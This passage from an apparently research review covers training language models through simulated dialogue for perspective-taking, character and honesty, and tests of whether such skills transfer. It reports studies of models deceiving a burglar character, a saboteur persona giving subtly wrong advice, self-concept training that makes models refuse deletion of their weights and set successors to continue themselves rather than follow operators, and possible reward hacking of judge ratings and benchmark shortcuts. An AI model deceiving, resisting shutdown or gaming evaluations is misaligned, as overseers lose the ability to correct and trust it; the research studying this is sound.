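Pang and colleagues tested MATRIX against more than ten other methods on four benchmarks, with GPT-4 and people as raters. In 875 human ratings, a tuned model with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 on agreement with human values. That was a strong result for 2024, but the ratings measure which answers people approved of, and a model can produce such answers for many reasons.

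They also argue mathematically that, under some assumptions, a critique written for the particular request improves an answer more than a fixed critique does. That seems right, but a model could write such a critique without acting out a scene. The case for simulation depends on whether acting out the scene helps the model notice harms it would otherwise have missed.

Pang and colleagues think the simulation activates knowledge of social norms that the model already has. This fits the earlier finding that models can infer mental states but then fail to use them. It also limits the method, because the simulation depends on that existing knowledge. If the model simulates the friend as endlessly forgiving, the summary will show little harm, and faking the illness will seem harmless.

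### Kindness as an objective

Hewson argues for a training method, whereas Stable Alignment and MATRIX are working systems with test results. In the first of the method's two parts, the model acquires theory of mind through stages loosely based on child development and neuroscience. It learns to act and to predict its surroundings, then to model itself and the environment, then to work out what others can see and recognise their goals. Later it imitates and simulates other agents, and finally it learns to share their emotions and track their separate beliefs.

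Hewson thinks this ability could work against people if the system has other motives, so the second part is an objective called kindness. The model should maximise the rewards of everyone it knows, now and in the future. With slightly tidier notation than the original, it chooses its actions to maximise

Σⱼ E[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · Rʲ(aₖʲ) ]

Here j runs over the people the model has information about, t is the present, k runs over present and future moments, aₖʲ is what person j does at moment k, and Rʲ is how rewarding that is for them. E is an expectation, because all of this is uncertain. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If the friend would get 5 from a warm night and γ is 0.9 per night, two warm nights are worth 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, so a plan that keeps the friend warm tonight and tomorrow is better than one that works only tonight.

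Nobody can observe Rʲ, the other person's reward, so Hewson has the model estimate it by assuming that other people's rewards and behaviour resemble its own. This works for two campers in the cold, because both of them feel it, but it fails if the friend dislikes lying close and the model does not. The assumption therefore fails when the other person is different, which is when perspective-taking matters most. It is also a very large assumption for a language model, which has never been cold.

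An objective of this kind could also reward a model for changing what people want when that is easier than giving them what they already want. Hewson offers the objective as an example and thinks the real one should come from a democratic process.

### Training the activations instead of the dialogue

Conversation might not be necessary for training a model to treat others more as it treats itself. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) train directly on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a prompt. Their method was inspired by empathy research in which extremely altruistic people showed more overlap between the brain's responses to self and other.

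They write prompts in pairs. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal, and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The program runs both prompts and compares the activations at one layer:

loss = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

Training reduces this difference. Nothing in the loss mentions honesty or names a correct room.

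The test puts the model in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one, and both the model and Bob want the expensive one. Bob asks where it is. Sending him to the cheap object counts as deception. The table gives results for the three models tested:

| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
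| With a prompt asking for honesty | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| After training, in a "treasure hunt" scenario | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct about where Bob thinks an object is | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |

The drop is large, and the honesty prompt had no effect, so the training did more than remind the models to be truthful. General ability changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Mistral stayed at about 7.3 and the larger models each lost slightly less than half a point. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception from small agents in a simple game where one agent can lure another into a trap.

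However, the test closely resembles the training, since both involve stealing an item and recommending a room. A model that would point itself to the valuable object may simply learn to complete Bob's sentence in the same way. When the researchers changed the name, the goal and the wording of the action in various combinations, the effect mostly persisted. But Mistral still deceived almost every time in the treasure hunt, and its deception rate in an escape-room scenario fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%. The larger models did much better on both.

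It is also unclear whether overlap explains the honesty. Gemma's deception fell by 90 points, but its overall difference between self and other didn't change on the measure used for the other two models. Carauleanu and colleagues found a decrease only when they measured a different set of layers.

The last row of the table matters most for perspective-taking, because a model that completely merged itself with Bob would be honest with him but very bad at false-belief questions. Two of the models kept a perfect score and the largest one slipped slightly, which is reassuring, but this is a single scenario. The training also targets honesty, which is different from care. A keeper who says "I'm keeping the blanket and you will be cold" is honest but doesn't show care for the other person.

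### Two copies of one character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) also used conversation, here between two copies of a model with the same personality. They built a public version of what AI companies call character training, which shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B each of eleven personas in turn. Some personas concerned style, such as sarcastic or poetic. Others concerned values: a loving assistant, a candid one devoted to human flourishing, and a saboteur that hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

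The training has three stages:

1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person for each persona, such as a humorous assistant's claim to be comfortable joking about its own mistakes.
2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the statements. The program then raises the probability of the teacher's answers relative to the student's own, a method called direct preference optimisation.
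3. **Introspection.** The student, which now has some of the character, writes 10,000 reflections on itself and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce these texts.

The reflections are responses to ten requests, with a thousand responses to each. One request is for a letter to an older version of the model, and another is for a long encyclopedia-style biography.

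Each copy receives a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the dialogue, with the persona's traits and a note that the other speaker is an identical AI system. In half of the conversations the prompt gives the copies complete freedom, and in the other half it invites them to reflect on themselves. After every turn the program swaps the "user" and "assistant" labels, so the copy about to speak is always the assistant and the other copy is the user. Maiya and colleagues chose ten turns because shorter conversations tended to lack creativity and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow.

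In one sample, a copy of the flourishing persona suggested that it might contribute by helping other people solve their own problems. Two sarcastic copies described watching paint dry in great detail.

Before training, the program removes the system prompt and private reasoning from the teacher's answers, and the system prompt from the reflections. The student therefore has to produce text in character without a description of the character. The program also removes the list of traits from the conversations, but keeps a short prompt stating that the other speaker is another copy and that both are free to do as they like. Maiya and colleagues kept this prompt because a conversation with oneself is so unlike ordinary training data.

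### What the conversations added

Models' descriptions of their own character often don't match how they act, so Maiya and colleagues measured their choices instead. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which it had chosen, gave it an ordinary user's request, and had a judge model identify the trait from its answer. They used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving persona, so the models ended up with similar preferences. They also avoided traits opposed to that persona that the constitution never mentioned.

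The researchers then tried to break the character by, for example, telling the model to stop role-playing. A separate program, trained to recognise the eleven personas, identified the right one more often after the full training than after distillation alone. On average, both methods beat system prompts and steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes.

In a harder test, the original model answered the first question in its normal voice, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked to hear more. The first two rows of the table give F1 scores, where 1 would mean perfect recognition of the persona in that second answer. The last row gives how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent:

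| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence, wins against distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The introspection stage clearly had an effect, but how much of it came from the conversations is unknown, because Maiya and colleagues never trained on the conversations and the reflections separately. They report that the conversations had much more varied prose, and that this improved the trained model's writing and reduced model collapse (the decline in quality when a model trains on its own output). They give no figures for either effect.

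The extra stage also increased the amount of training text from about 6 million tokens to about 14 million. Adding another 8 million tokens of the teacher's answers instead might also have strengthened the character.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the saboteur, which had learned to give subtly wrong answers. That seems to understate the losses a little, because Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one.

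GLM-4.5-Air, the teacher model, also judged the trait choices and coherence, so some of the improvement may come from the trained models sounding more like the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and suggest using human raters.

The design has a more basic limitation as a test of whether rehearsal makes a model consider other people. The two copies have the same goals, so neither has a different perspective to take. The loving copies talk about caring for people, but neither copy needs care. The same procedure also worked for the saboteur. It strengthens whatever character the constitution describes, so it is useful to someone who already knows what the values should be.

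### From transcripts to objectives

These experiments suggest several ways that self-generated conversation could change a model's objectives, meaning only what its choices consistently favour. One is through the choice of transcripts.

Suppose that 20% of blanket dialogues end with the keeper conceding. A filter keeps 60% of those and 30% of the rest, and after each round the model reproduces the proportions of what it trained on:

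| Round | Concessions before filtering | Kept from every 100 dialogues | Concessions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12 with a concession, 24 without | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 30 and 15 | 67% |

The filter is twice as likely to keep a dialogue that ends in a concession as one that doesn't, so the ratio of concessions to other endings doubles every round, rising from 1:4 to 2:1 in three rounds. A filter for pleasant conversation would have this effect without anyone intending it if dialogues that end in a concession sound more pleasant. A filter for the keeper's success would probably lower the share of concessions. If it kept 30% of the concessions and 60% of the rest, the share would fall from 20% to 11% in one round. Real training doesn't follow these numbers exactly, but the direction is the same.

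Which speakers' turns carry the training loss also matters. A training program can count errors on every turn, or only on some speakers' turns and use the rest as context. For example, one speaker might share generously while the other keeps what they have and lies about feeling ill. Training on both speakers' turns gives the model practice at both generosity and lying, while training only on the sharer's turns teaches it how a generous person answers a liar. The choice hardly affects which values the model learns in Open Character Training, because both speakers have the same character, but it could matter a great deal in self-play with opposing goals.

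If the instruction "you care about your friend" stays in the training prompts, the model learns to act caringly when a prompt tells it to. If the program removes the instruction but keeps the caring replies, the model learns to act caringly by default, which is why Maiya and colleagues removed the traits. Removing instructions could also do harm. A program that deleted the SOTOPIA goal "keep the blanket for yourself" while training on the keeper's replies would teach the model to be selfish by default.

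Finally, the model has to treat the voice in the transcript as its own. A model can write generous lines for a camper called Ben and still act selfishly as an assistant. Open Character Training addresses this by swapping the labels so that the character always speaks from the assistant's position. The link between the voice and the assistant also matters outside dialogue. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted first-person moral reflections into ordinary pretraining documents, and the benefits shrank when later training failed to connect that voice to the assistant.

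### How long the change lasts

Companies that train a model to be considerate often then train it on coding or sales. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study this sequence using a formal model of selection. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only those that choose the rewarded action are copied again.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole line dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Selection for survival across changing conditions can therefore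 preserve considerate behaviour that looks wasteful in any single episode.

Agents can also learn these proportions from experience, which Brennan and colleagues call socialisation when people supply the rewards. Later training that rewards only the task weakens what they learned. In a simplified version, an agent counts how often conduct and the task have each been rewarded. After 100 experiences in which conduct was rewarded, the agent breaks the rule a fifth of the time once it has had 25 in which the task was rewarded, and half the time once it has had 100. An agent that remembers only its last 50 experiences would break the rule every time after 50.

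Brennan and colleagues support this with results from small neural networks, so their numbers don't apply to language models, but two of their conclusions probably do. More social experience should make the effect harder to reverse, and violations can start long before the general tendency has reversed. They also consider prohibitions, which later experience can't erase but which do harm if the rule is wrong. The choice between rules and rehearsal therefore depends partly on how bad a single violation would be.

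### Changing choices without mentioning preferences

Values could also change without anyone selecting for them. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on short answers about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it is its weights, and that it ends when no exact copy of them exists. Others learned that they are the running process, the family of related models, their goal, or their stable preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 question-and-answer pairs. A separate model checked that no pair stated or implied a preference, a desire, an intention, a value judgment or a claim to be conscious.

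Hao and Ho then offered the models decisions that the training had never mentioned, such as whether to approve an update that deletes the old weights. The scenarios ruled out any effect on the work itself. Averages over the five models:

| What the model learned it was | Change in refusals to end that thing | Calls an identical system "me" | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | – | under 1% | 15% |
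| Its weights | +45 points | 70% | 53% |
| Its running process | +52 | 0% | 24% |
| Its model family | +27 | 39% | 42% |
| Its goal | +8 | 80% | 43% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83% | 45% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to give up the things they had not learned to identify with, so they didn't become more protective in general. Their choices also followed the definitions closely. For example, the version that identified with its weights approved replacement by an identical copy 74% of the time, but approved replacement by an unrelated system only 18% of the time.

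When Hao and Ho let the models configure a successor, untrained models set it to follow the human operator 96% of the time. The versions that identified with a family, a goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of their choices.

This training shows that text can change a model's choices even after every stated preference has been removed from it. The training included no conversation, so it isn't evidence that dialogue changes values. But the result is relevant to self-play, because self-play transcripts contain many incidental statements about who the speaker is. In Open Character Training, for example, the prompt in every conversation describes the partner as an identical system. Training on such text might make a model more willing to approve copies of itself, and that change wouldn't appear in rankings of traits such as "supportive" or "pedantic".

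Hao and Ho acknowledge that their results are limited by the use of one random seed, a small set of generated examples and forced choices in hypothetical scenes. Parts of the baseline also rest on few answers, because untrained gpt-oss-120b declined most questions about its own deployment. Its baseline for deleting weights comes from 9 usable answers out of 64.

A less dramatic reading is also possible. Characters in stories usually object when they learn that something will end them. A model that has learned to output "I end when these weights are gone" may just be continuing such a character consistently when it objects.

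### Caring, or only talking that way

The same doubt applies to the whole fourth view. A model trained on considerate transcripts may learn to speak as if it cared, without giving the other person's interests any more weight in its choices. Training on conversations encourages this because a judge can see a kind sentence, and the model can write one without giving anything up.

The existing tests only partly address the problem. Human ratings of MATRIX's answers measure whether people approve of an answer. Open Character Training shows that a persona survives an instruction to drop it, but the program that recognizes personas relies on text, so a model that kept only the persona's style would also pass. The self-other overlap test comes closer because the model gives up something it was told to want, though only by naming a room in a made-up house. Hao and Ho measured decisions, but only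 ones about the model's own future.

Better evidence would measure what the model does separately from what it says, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. The friend could fall asleep, so that nobody will know who had the blanket, and a program could record where the blanket ends up without any judge reading the dialogue. A model that only talks kindly would have no reason to share the blanket at that point, whereas a model that gives weight to keeping the friend warm should share it more often when the friend is colder and less often when the friend has a second sleeping bag.

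Cases where the kind response sounds unkind are also useful. If the friend shows signs of frostbite and wants to keep hiking, a considerate camper has to refuse and argue. Maiya and colleagues found that their flourishing persona was less sycophantic than their loving one, so the two kinds of training can produce different behavior, and these cases would be good tests for that difference.

Researchers could also add a control by training one model on warm conversations in which the other person ends up well, and another on equally warm conversations in which that person ends up badly. If both models then behave the same way, they have learned the tone of the conversations. None of the experiments above includes this comparison, and it would not be expensive with models of 8 billion parameters. Testing the models again after task-only training would show whether any difference lasts.

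Even a model that passed all this might be behaving well because it had recognised a test, as Hewson worries. Scenes that look like ordinary work would reduce that risk but not remove it. But if a model kept sharing the blanket in scenes it could not recognise as tests, whether it "really" cared would make little practical difference to the friend.

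## Whether the learned skill carries over to new tests, partners and people

A model that learns to get half the blanket may have learned to understand friends, or it may only have learned what works on one simulated partner in front of one judge. Researchers tell these apart by testing for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks. Some differences are harder to bridge than others, roughly in this order:

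1. New scenarios: the campers argue over a stove instead of a blanket.
2. New partners: a different language model plays the friend.
3. New scoring criteria: another judge or a group of people scores the conversation, or the judge looks for something that earned no reward in training.
4. New question formats: a model that learned to answer "Does the friend know?" has to list everyone who knows.
5. New kinds of task: a model that practised conversation answers questions about a story, or the other way round.
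6. Real people: a person plays the friend.

The table gives the hardest level at which each of the main experiments so far tested its trained model:

| Experiment | Hardest level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | New scenarios | Better predictions of replies in unseen conversations |
| Self-other overlap | New scenarios | No deception in the treasure hunt from two models, almost constant deception from the third |
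| Open Character Training | New scenarios | The persona survived instructions to drop it |
| ToMAgent | New partners | Higher own score than prompting with three of four partners |
| OMAR | New criteria | Gains on five untrained criteria, from a judge related to the training judge |
| Hierarchical reasoning (Wang, Chong and colleagues) | New criteria | Higher goal scores than GPT-4o from a judge not used in training |
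| SOTOPIA-π and SOTOPIA-RL | New criteria | Human raters saw about half of the gain that the judge saw |
| MATRIX | New criteria | Human raters preferred its answers to GPT-4's |
| Mind2Dialogue | New kinds of task | Better on all three belief measures for two of three models |
| UserLM-8b and HumanLM | New kinds of task | Less realistic as customers than a prompted assistant |

The trained model did not talk to a person in any of these experiments. People only served as raters or wrote the training text. This matters because simulated users are more polite and thorough than real ones. The table also has no entry for new question formats, which are easiest to study in models that learn from questions.

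### Better at the trained tests, no better at others

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, ran the most systematic test of this kind. They trained a model to answer questions about stories and dialogues, not to hold conversations, so their results bear on conversational training only indirectly. Their model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the size of most models in the SOTOPIA experiments, and they used three datasets:

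- Hi-ToM has stories built from templates, in which characters move objects and leave rooms. Its questions nest beliefs up to four deep and offer 15 possible answers.
- FANToM has conversations that characters join and leave, so some of them miss what the others said. The training questions had two options.
- ExploreToM has stories that a search program makes as hard as possible for language models. Another model then rewrites them as ordinary narrative.

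Each dataset supplied 900 training examples, and the seven possible combinations of the three produced seven trained models. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the required format earned another 0.1. Sarangi and Salam kept three things out of training: the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters, and the whole of OpenToM, a set of longer stories about moved objects. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

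| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held out) | FANToM lists (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, prompted to reason | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 71.7 | 93.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
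| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the datasets it had trained on, but none clearly improved on OpenToM. With about 600 OpenToM questions, chance alone could move a score by four points either way, enough to explain the whole range of scores, from 56.9% to 61.8%. Training on more datasets didn't help.

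The untrained model scored 27.0% on FANToM, well below the 50% that guessing between two options would give, so it was making a systematic mistake or missing the answer format. Correcting that one problem may account for much of the rise to 91.5% after training.

The model trained only on FANToM did slightly worse on the list questions than it had before training, which is the more worrying result. These questions concern the same kind of conversation as the two-option questions, and a model that had learned to keep track of who heard what should be able to list the names. Lists are harder because there are more ways to get one wrong, but that doesn't explain why the model didn't improve.

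### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

A first-order question asks where Anne thinks the ball is. A second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anne thinks it is, and so on. People and models normally get worse as the order rises. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode fell from 77.5% on Hi-ToM's first-order questions to 44.6% on the fourth-order ones. Sarangi and Salam got the reverse after training:

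| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, prompted to reason | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, scoring 94.2%, although it had never trained on them. A model that had learned to work through nested beliefs should not do better with four of them than with one, so the high score is not good evidence of transfer. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had found a pattern in the templates.

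Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified such a pattern. For 99% of third- and fourth-order questions, and 95% of questions overall, the answer is wherever the object was when the character named first in the question left the scene. Suppose Ann leaves while the ball is in the basket, and Ben, Cara and Dan then move it around. If the question is where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the ball is, the answer is the basket. A model can find this answer by looking up where the ball was when Ann left and ignoring the other three names.

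The rule probably isn't the whole explanation. Those two percentages imply that it also gives the right answer to around nine in ten of the easier questions, whereas the model trained only on fourth-order questions answered 35.0% of first-order ones correctly. That model may have learned to pick a location from early in the story. This would often work when four characters must all have seen the object there, but would fail on questions about a single character who stayed until the end.

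### A more favourable result and the data behind it

A few months earlier, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had reported much better transfer in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 Hi-ToM questions, none above third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. With reinforcement learning, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 82.8% on fourth-order questions and from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi, a dataset it had not trained on.

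The 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs did even better, scoring 94.5% on fourth-order questions and 81.1% on ToMi. Its written reasoning seems to have contained real information about the stories. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, that model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. The score was still 77.3% when they removed the reasoning's concluding sentence, which often states the answer.

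The smaller models' results give reason to doubt that they learned to reason about minds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score while its responses became 88% shorter, and it often repeated the answer in place of its reasoning. Even the smallest model went from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, which are hard for people. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, though it reduced the models' scores on school mathematics to almost zero. Lu and colleagues suspect that models can pass the tests without reasoning about minds.

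The two teams' results are consistent once we account for the datasets. Zhong and colleagues checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They asked a language model to propose simple rules from a small sample, then flagged a dataset if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points on other questions. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an option, revealed the answer. Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi failed, while OpenToM and ToMATO passed.

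Lu and colleagues trained on two flawed datasets and found transfer to a third, which also consists of script-written stories about moved objects. Sarangi and Salam also trained on flawed datasets but found no transfer to a clean one. The skill that transferred in Lu and colleagues' study may have been a habit that suits such script-written stories.

ExploreToM's search program makes difficult stories by looking for sequences of actions that confuse a particular language model, such as a character secretly watching an object being moved. But a story that confuses a model before it is trained on such stories can still follow a pattern that the model learns in training. For example, the right answer is "yes" for 22% of the original questions and "no" for only 4%, so Lu and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions.

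When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM alone, its score on that dataset rose from 62.0% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the method. Its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. Sarangi and Salam found a similar fall, from 44.4% to 37.1%, so two teams have now seen ExploreToM training make a model worse at another belief test.

Clean data gave better results. On OpenToM, reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for supervised fine-tuning. So a model of this size can learn the OpenToM questions when it trains on them, and the earlier experiment failed at transfer. Zhong and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on clean data improved scores on datasets the model hadn't seen. The pessimistic title of Sarangi and Salam's paper is therefore too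 broad, since their evidence is about small models that learn from flawed questions.

Simulated conversations can have shortcuts even without multiple-choice options. For example, a polite request might always win the blanket. Zhong and colleagues' check would be easy to adapt by writing the simplest fixed strategy for the sharer and comparing its score with the trained model's.

### Larger models

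There is little direct evidence on whether larger models avoid these shortcuts. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) covers models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models write a short rule before answering, for example that somebody who believes a jug contains oat milk will pour it for a customer who wants oat milk. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, this method averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 68.0% on Hi-ToM and 93.4% on OpenToM.

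Oh and colleagues took their test questions from the same four datasets as the training questions, so they measured transfer only to new stories. They did find that rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters mostly helped GPT-4o-mini answer correctly, while rules from smaller models made its answers less accurate. The reward did not depend on whether a rule was true, so a small model could earn the full reward with a rule that made no sense to anyone else.

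Indirect evidence suggests that model size matters more for transfer than scores on familiar tasks indicate. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model outperformed one a tenth its size by only 0.014 nats (a unit of log-probability) on the kinds of experiment they had trained on, but by 0.104 nats on unfamiliar ones, nearly the same advantage as before fine-tuning. If the same is true of belief questions, experiments with 7-billion-parameter models will underestimate how well a larger model would transfer. The larger model would still need suitable training data, because most of the fine-tuned models did worse on the unfamiliar experiments than the best model without fine-tuning.

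The strongest models still have room to improve on nested beliefs, at least when they answer without extended thinking. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1% when prompted to reason step by step. A more structured procedure called HOPTRACE raised their scores to 71.2% and 70.4%. This again looks like an ability that models have but don't reliably use, and better prompting may be an easier way to draw it out than training.

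### Knowing what somebody believes and predicting what they will do

Transfer can fail within a single two-sentence story. In SimpleToM, even strong models often recognise what a character doesn't know and still mispredict what the character will do. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. Asked whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and call animal control, GPT-4o reasoned step by step about how dangerous the snake was and chose animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour couldn't see into the box.

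Longer reasoning helps only if the model reasons about the right thing. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 62.8%. Among models with built-in reasoning, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 84.1%, but the later o1 scored 58.8%. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at judging whether behaviour was reasonable, with 65.8%. Models predicted behaviour well in stories about healthcare products, perhaps because safety training had made them careful about medical topics, but much worse in most other settings.

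The evidence on newer models is thin and doesn't show a consistent gap between identifying a mental state and applying it. *Jev-ToM* (2026) pools questions from several tests. On those that require applying a mental state, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 62.7% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 70.7%. But on the pool's BigToM questions, Luna scored 92.0% when it had to apply a belief and 65.0% when it had to identify one. Much of the gap in SimpleToM may therefore come from its stories, where the model has to infer that the character doesn't know the crucial fact.

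Saxena and colleagues tried to close the gap with a little training during the test. Before each question, their program adjusts a few added weights on related questions with known answers, then resets them afterwards. On SimpleToM, this raised scores 1.3 to 5.5 points above those achieved with a simple reminder of the character's mental state. Putting an answered question in the prompt, with no training, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0%. But its score for judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, although both tasks depend on the same fact about what the character knows. A model can evidently learn to answer one type of question without getting better at using the character's belief.

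*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead someone to believe a particular thing. This was harder for them than answering questions about false beliefs. GPT-5 did better than the human participants, while two older Claude Haiku models almost always failed. Performance on the two tasks was somewhat correlated for the mid-performing models, but hardly at all for GPT-5. Belief questions therefore can't replace a test of how a model acts, and a model that answers them all correctly may still not say the right thing in a conversation.

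### From simulated users to real ones

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice with simulated users helps assistants work with real ones. They think assistants answer too quickly because ordinary training rewards each reply on its own. A reply that asks what the user wants gets little credit because it doesn't complete the task.

CollabLLM instead rewards a reply for what it leads to. Let h be the conversation so far, m a possible reply and f the turns that might follow:

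reward(m) = average over f of R(h, m, f)

The program estimates this average by continuing the conversation three times from each reply, for up to two further turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. It then scores each continuation:

R = S − min(λT, 1) + J

S is success at the task, such as how closely the finished document resembles the one the user had in mind. T is the number of tokens, which λ turns into a penalty of at most 1. J is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engaged with the user.

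Suppose a user asks for help with a story about a camping trip. Writing a draft immediately might lead to continuations scored 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, because the user keeps asking for changes. Asking whether the story should be funny might lead to continuations scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The averages are 0.4 and 0.7, so the program trains the model to prefer the question. This is similar to ToMAgent's look-ahead, except that only the user's goal counts.

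The simulated user knows the target document, and its prompt tells it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way on writing, coding and mathematics. The table compares the best-known variant of their training, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies as it goes along, with the original model and with a prompt that encourages questions:

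| Simulated test | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement in the writing task, rated by a judge | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task performance improved modestly, while the engagement rating doubled. If the training reward rose in step with these scores, most of its increase on the writing task came from the judge's opinion. Reward hacking would likely produce this pattern, so the tests outside the simulation are important.

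In one of those tests, a model trained only on coding answered both clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it also failed to answer directly on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%, so some of what carried over was a habit of asking. The difference between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model also got better at recognizing when to ask.

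For the test with real people, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each was assigned a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic, noted down some ideas and then wrote the document with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which one they had. Each conversation lasted at least eight exchanges. Participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole experience at the end.

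Of the participants who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. More of them also found the assistant highly engaging (63.8% compared with 42.6%). Ratings of CollabLLM rose in the later exchanges, while ratings of the original model fell. Participants also spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which some found repetitive. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users liked being made to think, though one had to repeat information already given.

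Wu and colleagues summarise the result as a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This appears to be the percentage-point difference between the shares of people who gave their document top marks (56.9% and 39.3%). They report no significance tests. The published percentages fit groups of about 60 people, and at that size the difference in document ratings is borderline (p ≈ 0.055), while the difference in engagement is clearer (p ≈ 0.02).

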